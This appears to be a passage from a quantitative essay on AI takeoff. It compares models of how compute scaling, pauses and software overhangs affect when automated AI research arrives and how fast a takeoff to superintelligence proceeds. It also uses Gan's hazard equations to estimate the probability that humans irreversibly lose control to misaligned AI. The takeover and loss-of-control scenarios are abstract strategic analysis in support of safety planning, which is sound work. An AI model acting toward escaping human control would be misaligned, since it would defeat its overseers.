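| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 1.3 years | 4 years | well over 5 years |

Stopping in 2029 delays the automated coder by only about a year, because compute is already large by then and research slows only gradually. But takeoff becomes three times as long. Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years.

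The developer also explained why compute matters so much. Ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as much coding labour makes it only two or three times as productive. At the growth rates the project expects, compute accounts for about 70% of each year's gain in research effort. When compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been, and the company also loses the direct benefit of larger training runs.

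Whitfill and colleagues would expect an even worse slowdown. Their main model leaves out researchers, so without growth in compute, progress would keep slowing towards a standstill. The AI Futures Model also includes human researchers and increasingly capable AI researchers, who keep some progress going.

These runs seem to count against the claim that scaling makes takeoff smoother. In them, a world that keeps adding compute gets the automated coder sooner and then has a much faster takeoff. However, the runs don't include the danger that worried Altman, because when compute stays flat for good, nobody ever gets to use a large stock of idle chips.

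Kokotajlo has a similar worry. In the model's simulations, early automation usually goes with a fast takeoff, partly because of the assumption that AI which quickly improves at coding also quickly improves at research taste. He isn't sure this pattern is right. Part of him expects late takeoffs to be extremely fast, because by then the world will have vast amounts of compute and the first methods that work will probably waste a lot of it.

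Based on the developer's figures, a company that suddenly gained ten times as much compute would get roughly 2.5 times as much research done and could do training runs ten times as large. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would be 3.2 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, too, a pause that lets chips accumulate could therefore lead to a faster takeoff than steady scaling would, although in the published runs a lasting slowdown makes takeoff slower.

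### Scaling early, then more slowly

There seems to be no published run of the AI Futures Model in which compute grows faster before the automated coder and more slowly afterwards. We can roughly estimate the effect by combining the developer's figures with the earlier example of a permanent doubling, which brings advanced AI forward by 3.3 months when compute grows 4× a year.

When the automated coder arrives in that example, the company has about 1.36 times as much compute as it would have had at the same point on the baseline path, so research goes about 13% faster at the start of takeoff. If compute keeps growing at the usual rate, takeoff is shorter.

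If compute grows only 1.6× a year during takeoff instead of 2×, the extra compute is gone after 16 months, the usual length of takeoff in Kokotajlo's version. Larger training runs then contribute 0.27 OOM of effective compute instead of 0.40. Better algorithms have to supply the missing 0.13 OOM, but research is about 6% faster on average because the company has more chips for most of that time.

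The two effects cancel if takeoff covers about 2.5 OOM of effective compute. Early scaling makes takeoff slightly longer if it covers less than that, and slightly shorter if it covers more. A takeoff that runs all the way to superintelligence, mostly through better algorithms, could easily cover more than 2.5 OOM, so even Altman's preferred pattern of spending might not smooth it.

Both this derivation and the model leave out any compute that AI adds by designing better chips or running factories. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, thinks these could matter within a year. Partly for that reason, he raises the model's 43% chance of a takeoff under three years to 60%. If he is right, a company might find it hard to slow its compute growth during takeoff as planned.

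### How stable the model's dates are

In the December 2025 version, full automation of coding arrives 3 to 5 years later than in the project's previous model. The project attributes about one year of this delay to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another year to including compute for experiments at all. Since the projections for compute and staff changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

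Other assumptions move the date by much more than any plausible spending plan does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's has eight. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether time horizon doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Comparing two spending plans under the same settings partly avoids this problem.

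AI Futures Project has since tried to rely less on time horizons. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (April 2026), one of the forecasters said that a solid trend in uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) would be significantly better evidence. In August, the project added methods based on uplift and on AI companies' revenue. Compute still affects the forecast in the same way, because faster growth in effective compute makes uplift rise faster too.

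AI Futures Project moved its forecast again in an update of 10 November 2026, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If that forecast is right, most of the compute from data centres that companies haven't started building will arrive too late to bring the automated coder forward, but some could arrive during takeoff and make it faster.

### Three models compared

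The models measure different takeoffs, so their answers about length apply to different periods.

| Model and takeoff | Does extra compute bring milestones forward? | Does it slow takeoff? | What decides the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 20% to 100% automation | Yes | Only if spending then grows more slowly during takeoff (derived from the hand version) | The growth of spending during takeoff, which the user enters |
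| *GATE*, from the automation threshold to full automation | Yes (derived) | Yes, if later spending on chips rises by less than the stock of chips did (derived) | How the planner changes its later purchases when it already has more chips |
| AI Futures Project's model, from automated coder to superintelligence | Yes, in published runs | No, if compute keeps growing during takeoff (published runs). If its growth slows, the effect is small and could go either way (derived) | How much automated research depends on compute for experiments, and how far better algorithms have to carry takeoff |

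## Whether early scaling leaves a larger software overhang

In the AI Futures Project's model, the effect of early scaling on takeoff turns partly on how far better algorithms have to carry it. There is a simple argument that early scaling gives algorithms further to go. Suppose that takeoff begins when effective compute reaches some fixed level. In orders of magnitude (OOM), that level is a sum:

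spending + hardware efficiency + software efficiency = level at which takeoff begins

A developer who spends more to reach a given level of AI capability must have made less progress by other means. More improvements therefore remain undiscovered when AI becomes good enough to look for them.

The hand version of Davidson's model gives a rough idea of the overhang's size. Takeoff starts after another 2.4 OOM of growth, with spending and research each supplying 1.2 OOM over 24 months. If spending grows by 0.9 OOM a year instead of 0.6, takeoff starts after 19.2 months, when spending has supplied 1.44 OOM and research 0.96. Research has then supplied 0.24 OOM less than in the slower case, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 still to find during takeoff. Most of it is software, the part that AI researchers could find and use fastest.

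This argument also applies to changes other than spending. Pausing algorithm research while chip purchases continued would have the same effect, because compute would again make up a larger share of the total.

### Riché's three pools

Maxime Riché turned the argument into a small model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023). He had expected early investment to soften takeoff but changed his mind while working on the question. His model has three pools, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM): the remaining possible increases in training spending, hardware improvements, and software improvements. Capability is the total developers have drawn from the pools. Takeoff starts when this total reaches 36 OOM (10^36 FLOP), which Riché associates with AI that can automate roughly 90% of cognitive work, and ends when the pools are empty.

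Before takeoff, developers use up about 3.7% of what remains in each pool every year. When takeoff starts, the rate jumps a hundredfold, to 37% every tenth of a year, divided by a delay that differs between pools. The speed of takeoff is then:

takeoff speed = sum over the three pools of (original size × share remaining × rate of use)

The rate of software progress also depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run. A cluster that has just finished training a model can run many copies of it. Riché assumes that a developer with 100 times the budget trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute, so a cluster 100 times as big can run ten times as many copies. He also assumes that 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research, because they are all clones of the same researcher. Research output therefore grows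 with the fourth root of spending, and a budget 10,000 times as large makes research ten times as fast.

Riché then let developers use up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff.

| Peak speed (OOM a year) | Baseline | Spending pool used three times as fast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra AI researchers | 25.5 | 28 | 10% |
| With the extra AI researchers | 24 | 52 | 117% |

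Effective compute grows tenfold every 15 days at 24 OOM a year, and every week at 52. The larger pools of undiscovered improvements account for only the 10% in the first row. Nearly all of the increase in the second row comes from running more copies. The doubling implies that the developer enters takeoff with roughly 15 times the baseline's spending, since the fourth root of 15 is about 2. If 100 times as many copies did only five times as much research, the peak would be about 42 OOM a year instead of 52.

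Riché calls these numbers "much more illustrative than predictive". He chose the initial rate of 3.7% so that takeoff would start around 2040, and a constant that roughly cancels the effect of the copies in the baseline. The hundredfold jump is arbitrary, but it puts the peak at the start of takeoff, when the pools are fullest, and produces speeds about ten times the 2.5 OOM a year that Davidson's medians give one year before full automation. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research gradually, so developers have already found some of the missing software by the time research is at its fastest.

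As in the earlier saturation example, early spending doesn't change the takeoff if developers would have used up the whole spending pool by then anyway. A developer who spends early enters takeoff with more compute and less software only if takeoff arrives before the pool would have run out.

Riché therefore distinguishes timelines that are short because AGI turns out to be easy from timelines that are shortened by spending more. If AGI is easy, takeoff starts with smaller clusters, which can run fewer AI researchers, so it may well be gentler. If extra spending is what brings the same threshold sooner, the clusters are larger by then and takeoff is rougher. Altman's remark about short timelines fits the first case, but a plan to spend more leads to the second.

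If Riché is right, the way to lower the peak rate of progress is to make the available software improvements early. He suggests working on scaffolding, the programs around an AI model that let it make many attempts or divide up a task, because it gets more capability out of a given model at a higher running cost. Having ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 might be safer than starting with 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. The drawback is that the first AI researchers would arrive a year earlier, and the timeline model doesn't count the safety research that people would lose.

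Riché also tried the idea in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. He set spending to grow at the same rate before and after wake-up, then raised that rate. Peak speed went up, as his own model predicts. He concluded only that Davidson's model plausibly points in the same direction, and said this was clearly not enough to show that his own was correct. The test also can't rule out a benefit from scaling early and then slowing down, because spending in his runs keeps growing quickly throughout takeoff.

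One reader objected that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only if nobody is deliberately going slower. Davidson objected that the reserve of unused chips grows while developers wait. This is a correction to the spending pool, and it makes early scaling look better, but it doesn't affect how much software is missing when takeoff begins.

### Compute also finds algorithms

A more direct reply is that developers use most of their research compute for experiments, which are how they find better algorithms. If so, a developer who buys more chips also improves its software faster and may reach the threshold with at least as much software progress.

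In the model by Whitfill and his coauthors, where algorithms eventually improve in proportion to compute, the two effects cancel exactly. A developer that permanently doubles its compute reaches the threshold one compute doubling time earlier, with the same number of chips and the same algorithms it would have had at the threshold without the doubling, so the software overhang is unchanged.

More generally, some software progress depends on compute and some would happen anyway, because researchers keep thinking and companies keep hiring. Once the extra experiments have had their effect, a permanent increase in compute leaves this much software undiscovered at the start of takeoff:

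missing software = extra compute × software growth that doesn't depend on compute ÷ total growth of effective compute

The extra compute and the missing software are measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), and the two growth rates in OOM per year. If compute grows 4× a year and algorithms 3×, and no algorithmic progress depends on compute, doubling compute leaves 0.13 OOM of software missing. For an intermediate figure, we can use Tadepalli's formula, which gives labour and compute similar weight. Under it, if the research workforce grows 2.5× a year, a little under half of software progress comes from labour, and the missing software falls to 0.06 OOM.

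| What holds back software research | Software missing after a doubling of all research compute (OOM) |
|---|---|
| Researchers' time | 0.13 |
| Researchers' time and experiments, about equally | 0.06 |
| Experiments of a fixed size | 0 |
| Experiments that have to grow with the largest training run | 0.13 |

The last row shows what happens if an experiment is informative only when it is, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest run. A developer who doubles the compute for both its largest run and its experiments then gets the same number of useful experiments as before, each using twice the compute, and finds no more algorithms than the baseline does. So the reply requires both that experiments matter and that small experiments stay useful as the largest runs grow.

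The size of the software overhang also depends on how a developer scales. A company that doubles its final training run from 10% to 20% of its research compute, without buying chips, has to cut its experiments by a ninth. If algorithms respond to experiments in proportion, the company enters takeoff with about 0.16 OOM of software missing. That is more than it would miss after doubling all its compute, even if algorithms didn't depend on compute at all. Someone who wants early scaling to use up software should therefore prefer spending on experiments to spending on one giant model.

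### How replaceable are experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, or how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips, while if it is well above one, a company with enough researchers can keep making progress on the chips it has.

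In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they allowed for experiments near the scale of the largest runs, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to about zero. Both models use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu also warn that they had little data, especially on research compute and wages, and hope to run randomised trials.

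*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed evidence on this point. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest runs. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and more research could improve those extrapolations.

Riché's worry is strongest if labour can replace experiments. In that case human researchers are probably what holds software back today, so extra chips would leave software undiscovered, and millions of AI researchers could then find it quickly. The worry is weaker if experiments have to grow with the largest training run. Early scaling would still leave software undiscovered, but a huge AI workforce couldn't find it quickly without many more chips. The case for early scaling is best if small experiments produce most software progress and extra compute allows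 more of them.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

A developer who scales early also gains from algorithms that help mainly in large training runs. These algorithms produced most of the past progress that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for.

The experiments removed modern components, such as the activation function, the optimiser and the way word positions are encoded, from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, since multiplying the separate estimates predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for better data and other changes the experiments didn't cover, the total reduction for small models is still under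 100×, far below the earlier estimate of 22,000×.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, from about 77× at 2017 levels to 352× at 2023 levels.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
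| Smaller improvements together | 2.6× | 12% | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% | |

The steady algorithmic progress shown in the usual graphs may mostly reflect growth in compute. If developers had kept training runs at their 2017 size, the transformer would still have been valuable, but much less so.

An older analysis of the same period credited the transformer with a much smaller gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the source of the usual figure of 3× a year, estimated that gain at about 7×, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. It added that this could be too low if the transformer's main contribution was to give developers something worth using their compute on.

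The newer result's figure of 352× comes from extending two fitted lines to runs about a million times bigger than those in the experiments, where the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but the multipliers could change a lot. LSTMs have also been tuned far less than transformers and might scale better with more tuning. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

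However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, at a constant scale. The paper attributes this to algorithms, but faster chips also shorten training, so some of the gain may come from hardware. If a large part of it comes from software, there is plenty to discover without larger training runs.

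Scale-dependence also has a less comfortable consequence for early scaling. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A catches up with T. After that, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of useful software improvements.

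Suppose that takeoff begins when capability reaches 10^50 in this formula's arbitrary units. A developer with a T of 10^26 reaches that level when A is 10^24, and algorithms can then improve by 2 OOM before they reach the ceiling. A developer that scaled early and has a T of 10^27 reaches it when A is only 10^23, and its ceiling is also higher, so algorithms can improve by 4 OOM. The extra OOM of compute adds 2 OOM to the software overhang. It would add only 1 OOM if the pool of software were fixed, like Riché's.

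This happens only if finding good algorithms is the bottleneck before takeoff. If developers already have algorithms that need more compute, A is at the ceiling on both paths. The early scaler then reaches takeoff sooner and has no software overhang it could use without buying more chips. The transformer's growing advantage after 2017 looks more like this second case, since the design already existed and its value rose as training runs got bigger.

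Software's past dependence on scale may be a poor guide to how much software progress is left to find, because researchers looked for algorithms that suited the large runs everyone was building. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed number of chips, and no good way to test ideas for clusters that didn't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI trying to improve itself on fixed compute might look for exactly the methods that people have neglected.

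### Could software accelerate by itself?

A large software overhang is dangerous mainly if AI can use it up quickly. Chan and colleagues, more than 20 people including Davidson and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider what happens once AI does all AI research. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each discovery is harder than the last. They use r for the balance between these two effects. Progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

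Central estimates of r from historical data range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. The data are thin, and the calculation leaves out a possible compute bottleneck, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle. Tadepalli also leaves it out of a model of when AI labour can replace human labour in research, and says the model therefore can't show when a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

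We can use r to estimate how much the missing software matters. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of software progress, and that progress keeps accelerating until software runs out. With an r of 1.5, each OOM of software makes progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the 0.13 OOM that a doubling of compute leaves behind would raise the final speed by about 10%. The increase would be 15% with an r of 1.9 and 5% with an r of 1.2. If r is below 1, progress is fastest at the start, so extra software at the end doesn't raise the peak speed.

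Two 2025 reports from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, examine whether such an explosion would happen and how fast and large it would be. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first report estimates from past data that software progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration while people do the research. For that to happen, AI has to feed its improvements back into the work.

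Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong that feedback is today. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

The first factor is about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about 3× a year. The third is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which means that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

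For the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. This makes the product of the three quantities a little under 0.6. That is probably too high, since the staff were judging their own productivity and Cunningham and colleagues think they overestimated it. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average.

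This doesn't contradict an r above 1, because r describes research that AI has fully automated, while the 9% comes from companies where people still do much of the work. Both can be right if the feedback is weak now and becomes strong later. A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's coauthors describes the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in their model and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

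The evidence is more direct for Riché's strongest mechanism, the extra copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI researchers matched top human ones at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so it is unclear whether the last million copies would add anything.

METR tested a small version of this by paying for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents as quickly using up the easiest improvements. Spending more on human labour kept producing speedups for longer, at around $2,500 per 1%.

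If AI researchers during takeoff behave like this, a developer with twice as many copies gains much less than Riché's square root implies, and most of the jump from 24 to 52 OOM a year disappears. But the evidence comes from one task and from agents that are far from fully automated researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it evidently finds running more agents worthwhile.

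The remaining software improvements may also be of several kinds, each with a different limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no discovery can make them more than twice as efficient. AI could exhaust quick gains like this in a short burst, and progress would then slow until AI could also improve the parts of training that are harder to test. Any extra improvements that early scaling left undiscovered would raise the peak rate of progress only if AI could find them during the burst.

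### When the peak rises and when it falls

Early scaling can lower the peak speed of takeoff by leaving less room for spending to grow. It can also raise the peak by leaving the developer with more compute and less software when takeoff is fastest. We can combine these effects by adding the fixed-threshold argument to the hand version of Davidson's model.

For simplicity, we treat all progress that doesn't come from spending as software progress. Suppose a developer reaches some level of capability with 1 OOM more spending than the baseline, and therefore 1 OOM less software progress. We assume that its research then goes ten times as fast as the baseline's did at that level. A factor of about 3.2 comes from having more compute for research, following Gan's square-root rule. Another factor of 3.2 comes from having easier discoveries left, as a return to research of about 1 implies.

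| | Baseline | Faster before takeoff | Faster throughout | Faster before, slower during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth before takeoff (OOM a year) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spending growth during takeoff (OOM a year) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takeoff starts (months from now) | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| AGI arrives (months from now) | 46 | 38 | 33 | 44 |
| Length of takeoff (months) | 22 | 20 | 15 | 26 |
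| Spending when AGI arrives, relative to baseline (OOM) | 0 | +0.03 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| Peak growth rate (OOM a year) | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Peak growth rate without the fixed-threshold effect | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The spending plans are the same as before, but their peaks differ much more. Spending faster throughout now raises the peak by nearly half. Spending faster and then slowing down lowers it by almost a quarter, compared with 3% in the simpler version. This plan lowers the peak because, when research is fastest, the developer has less compute than in the baseline and has already found more of the software improvements.

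The peak goes up when:

research-driven growth at the baseline's peak × (10^d − 1) > fall in spending growth at the peak

Here d is how many OOM more the developer has spent than the baseline when it reaches the capability at which growth peaks. In this example, research supplies 5.4 of the baseline's final 6 OOM a year. If spending growth falls from 0.6 to 0.4 OOM a year, a d of only 0.016, or 4% more compute, cancels the benefit. If d is zero or negative, any slowdown in spending lowers the peak.

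For a developer that spends at 0.9 OOM a year before takeoff, the break-even rate during takeoff is about 0.55 OOM a year. Early scaling lowers the peak below that rate and raises it above. The amount of software missing when takeoff begins has only a small effect on the peak. In the last of the four plans, the developer enters takeoff with 0.13 OOM missing. If extra experiments had no benefit, 0.24 OOM would be missing, but the peak would rise only from 4.6 to about 4.9, because AI finds most of the missing software in the first half of takeoff.

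That does not help if automation suddenly makes research a hundred times as fast, as in Riché's model. The peak then comes at the start, when the early scaler's lead in compute is largest, so slowing down afterwards cannot lower it. Anthropic's staff say that AI already makes them much more productive, well before full automation. If they are even partly right, a single hundredfold jump is less likely, though a steep rise near the end would still fit the evidence.

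In the gradual case, the sign depends on whether spending growth falls during takeoff, and there are good reasons to expect the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI could sustain its own acceleration, the returns to buying compute would probably be high, and investment would rise further. For spending growth to fall, a developer would have to slow its spending just when an extra chip was worth more than ever. Running out of chips or money could force it to slow down, but otherwise it would probably need an agreement with its rivals.

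## Putting lost time and a smoother takeoff on one scale

If a developer manages to arrange its spending so that takeoff lasts longer, takeoff will usually still end sooner than it would have otherwise. To decide whether the longer takeoff is worth the lost time, we could count calendar months, weight the months by how useful they are, or convert both into a probability of catastrophe.

Counting every calendar month equally needs no judgement about what the time is for, but it largely decides the answer in advance. The months before takeoff and the months within it add up to the total time until takeoff ends. A longer takeoff therefore makes up for a shorter wait only if takeoff ends later, and extra compute would rarely delay the end. In the earlier example of a lab that halts for 12 months at the start of takeoff, the last milestone arrives 5.2 months sooner without the halt, which on this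 scale makes not halting a loss of 5.2 months with no benefit. Altman would presumably reply that a month in which AI is close to surpassing every human expert is worth more than a month in 2026.

### How much more a takeoff month must be worth

To allow for this, let one month of takeoff be worth w months before takeoff. A lab that doesn't halt gives up the 12 months of the halt. In exchange, its takeoff lasts 18 months instead of 11.2, a gain of 6.8 months. Not halting is the better choice if 6.8 × w is more than 12, so w has to be more than about 1.8. In general:

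break-even weight = months lost before takeoff ÷ months gained within takeoff

For a halt, this equals 1 ÷ c, where c is the share of the missed progress that the lab later recovers. We can apply the formula to several of the earlier examples.

| Case | Months lost before takeoff | Months gained within takeoff | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 12-month halt, if chips would have accumulated as usual | 12 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
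| The same, if chip growth would have halved | 12 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| The same, if chip growth would have stopped | 12 | 0 | none is enough |
| No 12-month halt before a 36-month takeoff, chips as usual | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Faster spending before takeoff, slower during it (hand version) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| The same, allowing for undiscovered software | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

When early scaling lengthens takeoff at all, the threshold is mostly between 1 and 2, unless a halt would have slowed the growth of the chip supply. But w doesn't mean the same thing in every row, because the halt example covers a later takeoff than the hand version. Someone could reasonably weight months in the later, more dangerous takeoff more heavily.

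Which takeoff months the lab gains also matters. About 6 of the 6.8 months fall in the first half of the capability scale, and only 0.8 in the second half. If months in the first half are worth no more than months before takeoff, the 0.8 months in the second half have to make up for the other six, so a month there would have to be worth about 7.5 earlier ones. People who want a slow takeoff because they worry about its last stage therefore get very little of what they want.

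Scaling can also bring takeoff forward through publicity. If a year of scaling produces a demonstration as striking as ChatGPT, and this brings takeoff forward by Christiano's figure of one to four weeks, the threshold rises from 1.8 to at most 1.9. With the critic's figure of 8 to 16 weeks, it rises to between 2.0 and 2.3. If chip growth would have halved during the halt, a 16-week shift raises the threshold from 3.3 to 4.3. These figures assume that publicity makes takeoff start earlier but doesn't shorten it. A demonstration that frightened people into slowing down would lower the threshold.

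### Reasons for a high or a low weight

The main reason for a high weight is that researchers can learn more from the AI they are worried about than from its weaker predecessors. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, a return to roughly the old pace for several years, and very slow progress after that.

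Gradual progress may also convince more people that AI is dangerous. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that people now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to the threshold they could look at what existing systems do. He thinks this could make an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence more likely than most people assume.

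However, much of this also applies to the months a lab loses by not halting. In the halt example, the lab already has an AI that can replace its programmers, and researchers would have had a year to study and work with it. Bostrom's windfall is also largest at the beginning, so if a takeoff already lasts 11 months, the next seven may be less useful than the first few.

Another reason for a low weight is that early research protects people for longer. A method discovered before takeoff can make every later model safer, rather than only the last few, as a discovery near the end would. Some preparation also takes years, however good AI is. Governments have to pass laws, negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and a few extra months during takeoff may not be much use if they haven't already started.

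### Gan's model of catastrophe

It is hard to argue about weights without saying what the time is supposed to achieve. Gan does this by asking how delay affects the probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. His equation for the danger at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that there hasn't been one yet. It has two parts. The state hazard, h, comes from having an AI of a certain capability in use, and people face it every month they spend at that level. The step hazard comes from training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the lab gains, so k is the danger per unit of capability gained. Both h and k can change as AI improves.

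S is the stock of safety knowledge, and it reduces both kinds of danger. Adding 0.69 to S halves them, and adding another 0.69 halves them again. To get the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, we add up the hazard for every month to get a cumulative hazard H, and then use:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

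Suppose a single stage of takeoff has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and is followed by a step with a hazard of 0.05. If the lab spends three months at this stage, the total hazard is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. If it goes half as fast and spends six months there, the total is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. Without any learning, going slower raises the total hazard, because the step is just as dangerous and people live with the existing AI for longer.

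Safety research can reverse this. In Gan's main scenario, the lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and each month of this research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Three extra months remove about 23%. If the remaining hazard was 1.0, the delay removes about 0.23 and adds only the extra 0.03. In this model, slowing down helps because it gives people time to learn, not because slow progress is safer in itself.

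Gan illustrates the opposite case with a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of the lab's compute, which extends takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that forces the lab to do its research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late in takeoff, when the existing AI is most dangerous.

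### The halt as a change in probability

We can use these equations to compare halting with not halting. Suppose the lab keeps doing safety research at its usual rate during the 12 months, then goes back to spending half its compute on capabilities.

| | If risk without a halt is 75% | If risk without a halt is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 75% | 25% |
| Halt, chips accumulate as usual | 52% | 14% |
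| Halt, chip growth halves | 46% | 12% |
| Halt, chip growth stops | 40% | 10% |

Gan gives the figures for no halt and for a halt with no chip growth, and the other two rows follow from his equations. On this scale, the hardware overhang cancels about a third of the benefit of halting. With a baseline of 75%, the halt lowers the risk by 35 points if chip growth stops, but by 23 points if chips accumulate as usual. Not halting is still clearly worse in every case, because the extra year of safety research lowers the risk much more than the faster takeoff after a halt raises it.

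This result depends almost entirely on Gan's inputs. He took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. He also took the project's judgement that strict regulation would lower the risk to about 40%. He represented that regulation as a 12-month pause without chip growth and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to fall that far. This gave him the 8.3% a month, so a year of research was bound to be very valuable in the model.

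Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. He also notes that others put the risk lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. A lower baseline means fewer percentage points are at stake, but it doesn't change whether halting helps, which depends on how productive safety research is and how the danger changes with speed.

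The equations also imply a value for w. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets a lab slow takeoff by using less of its compute for capability research. Starting from the usual half of compute, each extra month of takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. An extra month at the start, with the rest of takeoff unchanged, lowers it by 0.117. So a takeoff month is worth about 0.7 earlier months in this scenario, well below the 1.8 needed to justify early scaling.

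This isn't a good estimate of w, since it depends on the same assumptions. In particular, the scenario assumes that safety research is no more productive at the end of takeoff than at the beginning, which Bostrom would presumably reject. But people who think w is above 1.8 can at least see which assumptions they would need to change.

### When a pause helps most

Gan also asks when a lab should pause if it can do so only once. A month of waiting has a benefit and a cost:

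value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still to come − hazard of standing still

At the start of takeoff, the lab gains 0.086 of knowledge a month and has 1.39 of hazard ahead of it. The existing AI is still fairly safe, with a hazard of only 0.002 a month. The value is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls throughout takeoff and becomes negative after 15.9 months. By then, waiting adds more hazard than it prevents, because the existing AI is more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

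Stretching the last three months means living longer with a very dangerous AI. In this scenario, it is better to prepare for those months beforehand and then get through them fairly quickly. This is a little surprising, because three quarters of the danger falls in those months, so extra time might seem most valuable there.

Gan compares 12-month pauses. During each pause, the lab moves its research compute into safety, and afterwards it follows its original path a year late. The result depends on whether stronger AI makes safety research more productive and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones.

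| Safety research at the end of takeoff, relative to the start | Safety knowledge that stays useful throughout takeoff | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
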